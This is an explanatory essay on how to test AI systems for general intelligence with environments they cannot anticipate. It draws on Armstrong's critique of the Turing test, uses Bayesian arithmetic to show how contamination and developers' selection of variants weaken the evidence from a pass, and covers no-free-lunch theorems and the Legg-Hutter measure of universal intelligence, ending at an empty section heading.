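# Testing general intelligence with environments a system cannot anticipate, and how training on known tests spoils the evidence

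## The argument for tests that cannot be prepared for

Researchers judge artificial intelligence systems largely by tests. A system may score well because it is good at many things, including the few that the test samples, or because its developers built it to pass that test. Researchers cannot tell which from the score alone. One proposed remedy is to test systems on tasks that neither they nor their developers could have anticipated. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, argued for this in two short posts in 2013, using the Turing test, the most famous test in the field, as his example.

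An *environment* is a situation, such as a chess game or a conversation, in which a system receives observations and takes actions, and rules determine what happens next. *General competence* is a system's ability to do acceptably in many kinds of environment, including kinds it was not built or trained for. *Narrow competence* is the ability to do well only in the environments the system's developers had in mind and close variants of them. A *benchmark* is a fixed, usually published set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems.

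The distinction between competence at particular tasks and general competence is much older than computers. Descartes, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, held that a machine needs a particular organ for each particular action, whereas reason "is a universal instrument". He concluded that no machine could in practice have enough organs to handle every situation in life.

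Machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit examples, already has a safeguard against the crudest sort of preparation. Developers split their examples into training data, which the program learns from, and test data, which they hold back to score it. Without the split, a program could get full marks by storing every example with its answer. A spam filter, for instance, might learn from 8,000 labelled emails and be scored on another 2,000. A good score then rules out plain memorising, but it is little evidence of breadth because both sets of emails came from the same source. The filter may still be useless on text messages or next year's spam. Armstrong's proposal extends the safeguard by having testers hold back whole kinds of task, not just individual items.

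### Turing's game and the prepared list

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman who are out of sight, and has to decide which is which. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In the usual version today, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person. The questions can cover almost any field, and Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet, an addition sum and a chess problem. He compared the game to an oral examination, which shows whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". His imaginary examiner asks the writer of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". When the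 writer answers that it would not scan, the examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would.

According to Shieber (2014), in *no the turing test has not been passed*, Turing meant a computer to pass if judges did no better than chance at identifying it over an open-ended, wide-ranging conversation. Turing also forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the computer correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a variant of the game, points out that those figures are not the pass mark.

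Open-endedness matters because the number of replies a system would have to prepare grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Suppose an interrogator can say any of N things at each turn, and a good reply depends on everything said before. A list of prepared replies for a conversation of k turns then needs about N<sup>k</sup> entries. If N is 1,000, the list needs 1,000 entries for one turn and 10<sup>30</sup> for ten.

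The philosopher Ned Block described a machine of this kind in 1981 and said it had "the intelligence of a toaster". McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, worked out how it would have to run. The program looks up everything the judge has typed so far and prints the one reply stored for it, with stored delays so that a hard sum takes a believable time. Even in theory, this works only if the organisers fix the time limit beforehand and the judges cannot compare notes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports McDermott's estimate that a conversation of fifty exchanges would need about 10<sup>22,278</sup> entries, far too many to fit into the observable universe.

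A reader who commented on Armstrong's first post showed how quickly the number of possible questions grows. A tester could ask whether a big toe or a 747 is heavier, then whether a symphony or a sonnet is heavier, and then which of those two questions is better for exposing a computer. A programmer might anticipate the first two separately, but the third depends on the pair, so including questions like it squares the size of the list a programmer would have to prepare for.

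So nobody will pass a serious Turing test with a list. But a list is only the most extreme form of preparation, and ruling it out doesn't rule out cleverer, more compact methods. Armstrong thought such a method could carry a conversation without being good for much else.

### A pass by a machine built to pass

Armstrong's *The flawed Turing test* (2013) starts from Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell. It holds that the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts whatever it was meant to monitor. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is a shorter version of the same idea, that a measure people aim at stops being a good measure.

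One of Campbell's examples came from schools in Texarkana, in the United States. Outside contractors tutored children who had fallen behind, and their pay depended on how much each child's test score rose. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to items on the final test. Most people found that scandalous, but Campbell noted that they were still arguing about whether tutors could drill pupils on similar items from other tests. Both practices have counterparts in AI. *Contamination* is the presence of a benchmark's test items, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. *Look-alike training* is training on many new tasks made to resemble a benchmark, without the actual items. Campbell thought achievement tests could still be good indicators as long as teachers aimed at general competence and not at the scores.

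Armstrong gives the example of a school inspector assessing the all-round education of some 14-year-olds. The pupils contrast the factions of the French Revolution, answer quickly on prime numbers and play passable Mozart. The inspector is ready to approve the school, but then learns that the principal had expected these questions, because the inspector seldom varies them, and that the pupils had studied nothing else for three years. Their answers are still just as good, but the inspector can no longer infer from these three subjects how well the pupils would do in others.

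He then applies this to machines, imagining a world where nobody has heard of the Turing test and someone builds a machine to track rats across a city. If a tester gave it a Turing test on a whim and it passed, Armstrong would conclude that it was very likely intelligent, because nothing in its design was aimed at conversation and its ability to converse must come from something broader. In reality, nearly everyone in the field has heard of the test. So he expected that the first machines to pass would be dedicated systems, with every part tuned to passing, and he was willing to bet that the first to succeed would not be intelligent.

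In the discussion under the post, Armstrong compared two machines that both pass the test. One is a detailed copy of a particular human brain, and the other is a new system that its makers optimised to pass by crunching data. The copy's makers were aiming at accuracy, and a badly flawed copy would be unlikely to hold a convincing conversation, so its pass is good evidence that the copying worked. The other machine's makers were aiming at the pass itself, so Armstrong wanted further proof before crediting it with anything more. Even if the two transcripts were identical, the strength of the evidence would depend on how each system came to be able to pass. This dependence can be written out as a probability calculation.

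He feared a "super-chatterbot" that could do nothing except chat, but that a judge could expose only with long and tedious effort. If asked to plan something, it would produce a design that sounds good but fails. He cited as a precedent Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without showing any other skill of an intelligent being. He allowed that this was a matter of degree, and that longer and more intricate tests would justify more confidence.

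The Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on Turing's game, provided some evidence of the pressure he described. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it was widely accepted that entrants designed their programs solely to win the prize for the year's best competitor. Those programs were easy to detect, so the contest shows that a known test attracts purpose-built entries, but not that such entries can succeed.

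Philosophers disagree about whether success in the imitation game is good evidence of general intelligence. Keith Gunderson complained in 1964 that it is only one example of what an intelligent being can do, and compared the game's defenders to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when all it does is suck up dust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this, arguing that conversation draws on memory, arithmetic, the rules of games, a little politics and much else, and that it is inconceivable that a machine could be startlingly good at the game and bad at everything else. This reply is convincing for skills that a judge can check fully in text, such as arithmetic, but weaker for skills whose success shows only afterwards. A judge who reads a plan for moving a household across the country learns only whether it sounds sensible, which Armstrong expected a chatterbot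 to fake.

### The remedy, and a different definition

Armstrong proposed creating more varied Turing-style tests and keeping them secret. He said the tester should mix up the conditions, add requirements, change what the test measures and "be unfair". A reader objected that Turing's interrogator can already ask anything, so all of these are just Turing tests. Armstrong answered that he meant leaving the agreed format altogether. For example, the tester could extend the deadline without warning, offer a bet with real money, or require a video on some theme. The tester could also require a spoken conversation and give the system time to find and install voice software.

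In his second post, dated 21 May 2013, Armstrong proposed defining a general intelligence as one that does not perform stupidly in a novel environment. People usually define it as one that performs well in most environments, but no tester can try most environments, and the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a system that does well in all of them. Armstrong called his definition a small change of emphasis, but it changes the tester's task from estimating average performance to looking for a novel environment where the system performs stupidly.

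Readers reasonably asked what "stupidly" means, and Armstrong admitted that he had not defined it well. The closest he came was a minimum standard, that the machine should not be extremely stupid in any area where humans have minimal competence. In practice, that meant testing machines outside their speciality, such as by giving a chatterbot calculus problems, having a calculus program compose music, or having a music program chat. He also treated generality as a matter of degree, since individual people do badly in many areas too.

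The second post's argument depends mostly on the claim that a test reveals more when there are fewer restrictions on what it might be. If a tester announces that the exam will cover one of three subjects, the tester learns from a pass that the system can manage perhaps those three. If the tester could have chosen any subject and happens to choose map reading, the tester learns much more from a pass on that one test, because the developers could not have prepared the system for every alternative.

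This holds only while the developers don't know what the test will be, because if they find out early enough, they can add the specific skill it requires. Armstrong suggested that if a system optimised for language could control a mechanical arm well enough to catch balls, that would be huge evidence of general intelligence. A reader replied that predicting a ball's flight is easy for a computer, and that anyone could add a ball-catching module to a language system. Armstrong agreed that added modules would undermine the inference, which was why he cared so much about where a system's skills came from.

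### Three properties that need separate procedures

Armstrong's advice to be secret, varied and unfair combines three properties that a test can have independently, and each takes different work to achieve.

An *unanticipated test* is one whose content and format neither the system nor its developers could prepare for specifically. Making one requires secrecy and fresh material, but the tester doesn't have to want the system to fail. A test on a subject drawn at random from a sealed envelope qualifies, though a random draw may well miss the one area where the system performs very badly.

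In an *adversarially chosen test*, someone trying to make the system fail selects the items, ideally after studying how it behaves. This requires a motivated person with access to the system. The pool of possible items need not be secret, but if it is a short published list, developers can prepare for the items on it.

The tester may change the rules, including the format, deadline, scoring or permitted actions, shortly before the test or during it. For example, if the table in Block's machine covers every conversation of up to an hour, a judge can defeat it by carrying on for another ten minutes, without asking any clever questions. But a sudden change can also make a competent system fail, as it would many people. Armstrong conceded that his criteria were unfair to the machine and that he knew of no method that avoided both wrong passes and wrong failures.

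Turing's game is already hard to prepare for, because the interrogator is an opponent and nobody knows the questions beforehand. But the format is public and never changes. The system always holds a typed conversation and tries to seem human. Developers can prepare for that format without knowing the specific questions, and Armstrong's additions are meant mostly to make such preparation harder.

### The machines that came instead

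In *[LINK] The future of the Turing test and intelligence measures*, Armstrong expected a series of announced passes, each followed by a long argument over whether it was a true one. The announcements came, including one in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, where Jones and Bergen (2025) reported a pass in Turing's three-party format. But the systems were not the ones Armstrong had in mind. A large language model learns to produce language from the statistics of an enormous body of text, and then from feedback on its answers. Its developers were not trying to win the imitation game. Such models could also do more than chat. By 2020, GPT-3 could produce computer code, music and technical manuals, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In these respects, language models are closer to the rat-tracker than to the chatterbot.

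Language models are not very close to the rat-tracker case, however. Nothing in the rat-tracker's history resembled conversation, whereas a language model has learned from a great deal of human conversation. Armstrong had suggested in his second post that the space of conversations might be smaller than it looks, and that internet data with "reasonably cunning algorithms" might be enough to talk as well as a person. GPT-4.5 was also given some preparation for the test itself. Interrogators judged it to be human in 73 per cent of games when its instructions gave it a persona to play, and *Who are you?* describes the effect as strongly dependent on those instructions. Armstrong's argument needs a clear line between what a system was built for and what it was not, and that line is hard to draw for a system trained on a large share of everything people have written.

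## How much a pass tells you

When Armstrong's inspector learns that the school drilled its pupils, he has to change his verdict even though their answers haven't changed. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much to change it and which facts a tester needs before drawing any conclusion from a reported pass.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.1 is the same as odds of 1 to 9. In odds form, the rule is a single multiplication:

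posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Here the claim is that a system has general competence, and the alternative is that its competence is narrow. Generality is a matter of degree, but two categories keep the arithmetic simple. The prior odds are the tester's odds on the claim before the test, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a general system would pass, divided by the probability that a narrow one would. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in science done with AI, treats this ratio as central to what evidence is. A result that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false provides no evidence, no matter how many such results someone collects.

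Suppose a tester starts with a probability of 0.1 that a system is generally competent. A generally competent system would pass the test with probability 0.9, and a narrow system that nobody had prepared for the test would pass with probability 0.01. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.01 = 90, which turns the tester's odds of 1 to 9 into 10 to 1, or a probability of about 0.91.

Suppose 1,000 systems take the test, of which 100 are general and 900 are narrow. If 90 of the general systems and 9 of the narrow ones pass, then 90 of the 99 passes come from general systems.

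Suppose developers had optimised all the narrow systems on the test, so that each passes with probability 0.8. Then 720 narrow systems pass alongside the 90 general ones. The probability that a passing system is general is 90 in 810, or about 0.11, so the tester learns almost nothing from a pass.

Usually the tester doesn't know whether anyone prepared the system. If there is a 20 per cent chance that a narrow system was optimised, about 151 of the 900 narrow systems pass, nearly all of them optimised ones, and the probability comes to about 0.37. Other levels of suspicion give these results:

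| Chance that a narrow system was optimised | How often narrow systems pass | Likelihood ratio | Probability of general competence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 90 | 0.91 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 50 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 18 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.17 | 5.4 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 2.2 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 1.1 | 0.11 |

The general system's chance of passing is 0.9 in every row, so the last column varies only with p, the rate at which narrow systems pass. The value in that column is 1 / (1 + 10p).

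Even a 5 per cent chance of preparation lowers the probability that a system that passes is general from 0.91 to 0.67. Making the test harder for unprepared systems barely helps, because prepared systems produce most of the false passes. In the 20 per cent row, if unprepared narrow systems never passed, the probability would rise only from 0.37 to 0.38. A designer with limited time would do better to make preparation less likely or less effective.

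Doubts about preparation matter much less for a fail than for a pass. A fail cuts the probability that the system is general from 0.1 to about 0.011 if nobody prepared the narrow systems, and to about 0.013 if there was a 20 per cent chance that somebody did. But how much a fail tells you depends heavily on whether the test is fair to general systems. If an odd format makes half of them fail, a fail in the 20 per cent case still leaves a probability of about 0.06.

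People who disagree about the prior can still agree about the ratio. Someone who starts at 0.5 instead of 0.1 ends at 0.99, 0.84 or 0.53 in the three worked cases. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. Anyone who gives it a prior of exactly zero will stay at zero after any pass, since zero times any ratio is zero. But Landgrebe and Smith also write that a spoiled test only fails to establish that a capability is present, and doesn't show that it is absent. This is consistent with the arithmetic, because a ratio near 1 leaves people at about their prior and doesn't push them below it.

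### Finding the numbers

The tester can estimate some of these probabilities by experiment. To find out how often general systems pass, the tester can give the test to people who have never seen anything like it, and note how many fail only because the instructions confused them. For unprepared narrow systems, the tester can run programs that developers finished for other purposes before the test existed. For optimised narrow systems, the tester can train one on practice tasks and see how well it does.

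The chance that developers prepared the system for the test has to be estimated from the system's history: when the test's format became public, when the system's training ended, whether the developers had been reporting scores on that test, and how many versions they tried. A report of a pass that omits these facts omits much of the evidence. The answers will be rough, so it is sensible to run the calculation with a low and a high figure for each. If the result runs from 0.2 to 0.85, the test didn't settle the matter.

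The ratio also changes over time, even if nobody edits the test. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that the information in a published benchmark's score depends on the benchmark's age, its exposure and its mix of easy and hard items. Exposed items are worse at separating strong models from weak ones, so much of what a heavily exposed benchmark can still reveal comes from the few items that are both difficult and uncontaminated. A ratio calculated when a test was new will therefore overstate the evidence that a pass provides for a later system's intelligence.

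*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) distinguishes a score from "score confidence", which is how credible the score is as a sign of genuine generalisation, so a high score can come with low confidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a model that scores 95 per cent on a reasoning test may have learned to recognise and solve that specific format.

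One pass on an unrelated task is much stronger evidence than several on variants of the same task. Likelihood ratios multiply when results are independent, so evidence can build up quickly. But *Phantom Evidence* warns that successes that share a shortcut or the same contamination are correlated, and that the evidence from them levels off. Suppose the system in the 20 per cent case, where the ratio was 5.4, passes a second test of the same type. If preparing for one test also prepares a system for the other, most of the narrow systems that passed the first will pass the second too, and the probability is about 0.41. Multiplying by 5.4 twice would wrongly give 0.76. If the second test is so different that the earlier preparation is useless, the probability rises to 0.98.

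### Selection without intent

Armstrong wrote mostly about machines designed to pass a test. But a narrow system can also come to suit a test without anyone intending it, and the calculation still applies because it doesn't include developers' intentions.

A reader of his first post made this point using genetic algorithms, which produce many variants of a program, keep those that score best, and vary them again. A system developed this way in a particular set of environments is optimised for that set, even if nobody designed any part of it with those environments in mind. The reader concluded that its success there, or on very similar tasks, should not count as evidence of general intelligence.

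The same thing happens whenever a developer tries several systems and reports the best. Suppose a company has 20 unprepared narrow variants, each with a 0.01 probability of passing. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.18. With 100 variants, it is about 0.63. An outsider who sees only the winner should use those figures in place of 0.01. Even if a general system were certain to pass, the probability of general competence after the announced pass would be about 0.38 with 20 variants and 0.15 with 100. One company's variants tend to resemble one another, so the effect is smaller in practice, but the outsider can't correct for it without knowing how many variants were tried.

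Some companies have done this on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two anonymous models. Landgrebe and Smith describe findings that these companies privately tested many variants there before a release and then published only the best-performing one.

A variant selected for its high score may have been lucky, or it may have a real skill that works only on that type of item. Fresh items of the same type will probably show whether it was lucky, but a variant with the limited skill will pass those too, so the tester needs a different type of task to detect the limit.

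Selection also happens across a whole field, because researchers tend to keep and copy methods that raise scores on well-known benchmarks. A developer who has never looked at a benchmark may still start from a method that survived because it did well there. So a company's truthful statement that it did not train on a test lowers the narrow pass rate, but not all the way to 0.01.

### A copied brain and a purpose-built program

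The same answers can be stronger evidence of general intelligence from one system than from another. The clearest example is Armstrong's comparison between a copy of a human brain and a program optimised to converse. Suppose both systems produce the same transcript, and the tester initially gives each a 0.1 probability of being generally intelligent.

With the copy, the tester doubts only whether the copying worked. A badly flawed copy would rarely pass, so 0.01 is a reasonable estimate of its chance of passing, and a pass raises the probability that the copying worked to 0.91. An accurate copy also has the original person's other abilities, including those nobody tested.

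For the purpose-built program, 0.8 is more realistic, and the tester's final estimate is 0.11. A judge with only the transcript could not tell which figure to use.

The copy keeps its advantage only if its makers built it to match the brain. If they adjusted it until it talked properly, they would have been selecting for conversation, and the pass would be weaker evidence. The tester should ask whether they checked the copy against measurements of the original brain or against how well it conversed.

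Philosophers also disagree about such copies. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines a machine that calculates the changing states of all your neurons and uses the results to behave exactly as you would. He thinks the machine is arguably not intelligent, because working out what your thinking would produce may not itself be thinking. He admits that he has only sketched this argument. Armstrong was willing to call an accurate copy conscious if we call people conscious. The dispute doesn't affect general competence as defined here, because by assumption the machine would cope with any situation that you could.

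### If behaviour is all there is

Several of Armstrong's readers objected to his interest in where abilities come from. One said the important thing is how an agent acts, not what powers its actions. On that view, a pass counts the same however the system achieved it.

Block designed his lookup table to refute a careful version of this view, that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He pointed out that English has a finite number of words, so people could type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. In principle, a team could list every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps by imagining what his Aunt Bertha would say. The machine would then only have to look up its next reply in the list.

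The machine has the required capacity, but Block thought it plainly unintelligent because all the intelligence in its replies came from its programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he called *psychologism*.

He supported this with a chess story. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, black against one and white against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game, so they are really playing each other. Jones looks like a genius until people learn his method.

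One objection is that any machine's intelligence would then belong to its programmers. Block replied that if programmers give a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence is the machine's own, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to its parents. The table is different, because when it prints a clever pun, somebody thought of that pun for that exact conversation. Another objection is that no such table could exist. Block answered that he was attacking a definition, and that even a conceivable exception is enough to refute a definition.

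Others have challenged his verdict on the table. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. McDermott goes further and doubts that we can be sure it lacks intelligence. Programmers could build the table without writing the replies themselves, by starting with a program that models a human mind and converting it automatically, much as software tools rewrite a program to run faster. The table would then be an optimised version of the original program, so anyone who considers that program intelligent should hesitate to deny that the table is.

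In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks where a giant lookup table that talks like a person came from. A table filled at random would almost never talk like a person, so one that does needs an explanation. Somebody may have calculated the entries from a brain, or searched a vast number of tables and picked one that worked. Yudkowsky compares the table to a mobile phone, which can utter philosophy only because a philosopher is on the other end. He was writing about consciousness, but the same reasoning applies to competence. A pass that would be very unlikely for an unprepared narrow system also needs an explanation, and the tester is trying to find out whether that explanation is general ability, preparation or selection.

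Armstrong told a reader that a genuine table would be impossibly large but "might well be intelligent". It would count as intelligent if it had general skills, such as making long-term plans that worked. So he did not need Block's psychologism. He could agree that behaviour is what matters and still care about a system's history, because a tester sees only a small part of the system's behaviour and has to infer the rest.

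Driving tests involve the same inference. Suppose two learners drive the examiner's route perfectly, but one has practised all over the county and the other has driven only that route, 200 times. Even an examiner who cares only about how people drive, and not about what goes on in their heads, should expect the two to drive differently in the next town.

Saying that a pass is a pass confuses how a system behaved on one occasion with how it would behave on all the others. Block could ignore the difference because he stipulated that his table had a sensible reply to everything, but a real tester sees only a sample of a system's replies.

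### Evolution and schooling optimise people too

If optimisation undermines a pass, it might seem to undermine human passes too. The reader who raised genetic algorithms argued that people fail many cognitive tests because their ancestors never faced anything similar, so perhaps humans are not generally intelligent either, just optimised for certain tasks. Another reader argued that evolution gave people dedicated machinery for seeing, moving and speaking, and that their general reasoning could not come close to replacing it.

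But as a comment under Armstrong's second post pointed out, people also acquire skills they did not evolve to have, such as flying planes. Such skills are the right sort of evidence for general intelligence, because optimising for some environments makes success less informative only in those environments and similar ones. A toddler's ease at recognising faces is weak evidence of general competence, since evolution had every opportunity to select for it.

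Armstrong said that scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, are closely related to intelligence for people who haven't trained for it. A heavily coached pupil's score therefore deserves some suspicion as a measure of intelligence, as does the score of a machine trained for its test.

Even so, we can reasonably read more into an ordinary human pass. Employers and teachers have watched many people cope with unfamiliar jobs, towns and tools, so the prior for general competence in a human candidate is already high. They also know which abilities tend to go together in people. For example, someone who can follow a difficult legal argument can almost certainly plan a trip to the shops. These abilities go together because of how humans develop, so a machine that learned to follow legal arguments in some other way may not be able to plan the trip. Human exams rely on this background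 knowledge, so a pass may mean much less when the candidate is a machine, even if nobody has leaked the questions.

### Training that makes a system general

The strongest objection to Armstrong's argument is that training for a broad enough test might produce real competence instead of faking it. One reader said that a system can't be overfitted to the Turing test, because the judge may ask about anything and choose each question based on earlier answers. He cited results in the theory of computation that, by his account, imply a program has almost no chance of passing such a test unless it contains an efficient method for the whole range of problems.

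This amounts to claiming that the 0.8 in the calculation is far too high. If even an optimised narrow system passes only one time in ten, a pass raises the tester's probability that the system is generally intelligent from 0.1 to 0.5. If it passes one time in a hundred, optimisation does not weaken the evidence, and the probability after a pass is back at 0.91. Armstrong accepted that this might be so, and that passing for an ordinary person might be impossible without general intelligence, but he wanted more proof when the system had been optimised for the test.

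Watson had made him cautious. He told the same reader that he had not thought a machine could play *Jeopardy!* so well without general intelligence, which means he would have wrongly put the narrow pass rate close to zero. The reader answered that a quiz is a poor comparison, since the clues stay the same whatever the contestant says and nobody can steer the game towards a machine's weak points. That is a good reason to expect fewer false passes on an interactive test, but it doesn't tell us how many to expect. His mistake about Watson is a reason not to guess the rate from how broad a test feels.

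Training can also make a narrow program generally competent, if its developers train it on enough different things. A system's training history should therefore raise the prior probability that it is general, as well as the expected rate of false passes. Suppose a system's training was so broad that the tester starts with a probability of 0.5 that it is general, but so close to the test that a narrow system with the same training would pass with probability 0.8. A pass then raises the tester's probability only to 0.53. The tester's confidence in the system may be justified, but nearly all of it comes from knowing how the system was trained.

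To find out whether the training worked, the tester has to give the system a task unlike anything it was trained on. If narrow systems pass that task only one time in a hundred, a pass would raise the probability that the system is generally intelligent from 0.53 to 0.99.

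## Choosing which environments count

A tester who wants a task unlike anything in a system's training has a great many options, including catching a ball and acting in a world where every habit that has worked suddenly stops working. Armstrong accepted that no system can do well in every environment. The tester therefore has to decide which environments are fair and which failures to ignore.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

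Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that whatever an algorithm gains on one class of problems, it loses on another. Their basic theorem is about search. A problem here is a function f that gives each of a finite set of options one of a finite set of scores. An algorithm tries the options one at a time, never the same one twice, and may use the scores so far to choose what to try next. For any two such algorithms a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub>, and any number of tries m:

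Σ<sub>f</sub> P(d | f, m, a<sub>1</sub>) = Σ<sub>f</sub> P(d | f, m, a<sub>2</sub>)

Here d is a list of m scores in the order they turned up, and P is the probability that the algorithm gets exactly that list on problem f. The sum gives every possible problem the same weight. On average across these problems, any two algorithms therefore find good options equally fast, and neither beats picking at random.

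Three closed boxes can each be empty or hold a coin, which gives eight possible arrangements. Whatever order you open them in, you find your first coin in the first box you open in four arrangements, in the second box in two, and in the third in one. In the remaining arrangement, there are no coins. A clever plan for choosing the second box can't help, because across all eight arrangements the contents of the first box are unrelated to the contents of the others.

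A similar theorem covers learning from examples. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) explains that every learner gets exactly 50 per cent of unseen cases right, averaged over all possible ways of sorting cases into two classes. If every way of labelling emails were equally likely, a spam filter would classify new emails no better than a coin toss.

### A nemesis for every predictor

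Suppose a program has to guess the next digit in a series of 0s and 1s. It guesses whichever digit has come up more often so far, or 0 if they are tied. Its environment computes each guess and then produces the other digit.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program's guess | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Digit produced | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The program is wrong every time, although the series is very simple. A second program, which starts with 1 and then always predicts that the digit will change, would get the whole series right. But the second program would also be wrong every time in an environment that always does the opposite of what it predicts. That environment produces 0, 0, 0, 0 and so on, which the first program always predicts correctly.

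The same trick defeats any predictor that follows fixed rules. Anyone with a copy of the rules can work out the whole series beforehand, so the environment doesn't have to depend on the predictor's guesses as they are made. If a predictor uses chance, the environment can produce whichever digit the predictor is less likely to guess, and the predictor will be right at most half the time on average.

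This also shows why the uniform average is the same for every fixed-rule predictor. There are 64 possible series of six binary digits, and each produces a different pattern of right and wrong guesses from a given predictor. So exactly one series makes it wrong six times and one makes it right six times. The average is three correct guesses, whether the predictor uses a sophisticated rule or always guesses 0.

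### Objections to the uniform average

Critics of the theorems accept the proofs but think the average has little to do with the real world. Nearly all the problems in it are noise. For example, fewer than one in 1,000 series of 100 binary digits can be produced by a program shorter than 90 digits, because there are too few short programs. The average also gives equal weight to worlds where experience misleads and worlds where it helps. One of Armstrong's readers asked whether people would count as stupid in a world where something that has happened before becomes less likely to happen again. Perhaps they would, but it is hard to see why their performance in such a world should matter to a tester.

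*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) argues on philosophical grounds that a uniform average over problems is wrong. If simpler problems get more weight, some learners are better than others. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* argues on more practical grounds that the problems people care about share a good deal of structure, and that neural networks happen to be biased towards that structure.

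Favouring simple problems helps much less with search. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) found that it gives good algorithms quite a small advantage, at least in the long run, because some simple problems are hard. Suppose one option in a million scores 1 and the rest score 0. A very short program can describe that problem, but the only way to solve it is to keep trying options. A tester who picks environments for their simplicity still has to check that a competent system could succeed in them.

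### Weighting environments by simplicity

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, such as a program, a dog or a person, and at each step it receives an observation and a reward from its environment. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player eventually notices and changes the guess.

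They then combine the agent's results in all environments into one number:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward the agent can expect in μ.
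- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program halves it.

The weights come from Occam's razor, the rule to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. But the formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that rewards agents, on average, for expecting the simpler pattern.

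Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, scores very low under this measure. Chess is only one environment, and a fairly complex one, so it has a tiny weight. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a crude learner that notes which action has brought the best reward after each observation, repeats it 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. This learner detects at least some of the pattern in many environments, whereas Deep Blue misses even trivial patterns outside chess.

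The no-free-lunch theorems don't apply here, because the weights aren't uniform. Every predictor still has an environment that defeats it, but these environments get different weights. The one that defeats a complicated predictor may need a program about as long as the predictor itself, in which case it gets very little weight. The one that defeats a simple predictor is always simple, so it gets more. That seems right, since a system that can't predict the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 should score lower.

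Nobody can calculate Υ. The sum has infinitely many terms, and no general procedure can find K. To be sure a program is the shortest, you would have to rule out every shorter one, but some of those run forever and no method can always tell which.

The answer also depends on the *reference machine*, which is in effect the programming language used to measure length. Changing the language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two languages. Each weight therefore changes by at most a fixed factor, but that factor can be enormous. In a language with a one-bit command for chess, chess would have half the total weight, and Deep Blue would probably overtake the crude learner. Legg and Hutter suggest using only simple reference machines and expect the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they admit they have no elegant solution.

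Some critics reject the weights themselves. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) does not accept Occam's razor as a reason for the definition. Certainly, a good rule for choosing between explanations need not be a good rule for choosing test items, since users of the system may never meet the simplest environments.

Favoring simple environments also leaves out other people. An environment that contains an intelligent rival gets almost no weight, because its program has to include the rival and is therefore long. In *Extended subdomains*, Alexander proposes letting the environment run a copy of the agent under test. A short program could then have an agent play rock-paper-scissors against a copy of itself that trains twice after each move. But an environment designed to defeat whichever agent is being tested also becomes short, since running the copy to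 predict the agent's move and then doing the opposite takes only a line or two. Testers would have to leave that environment out, because every fixed-rule predictor fails it equally.

### A test that adapts to the agent

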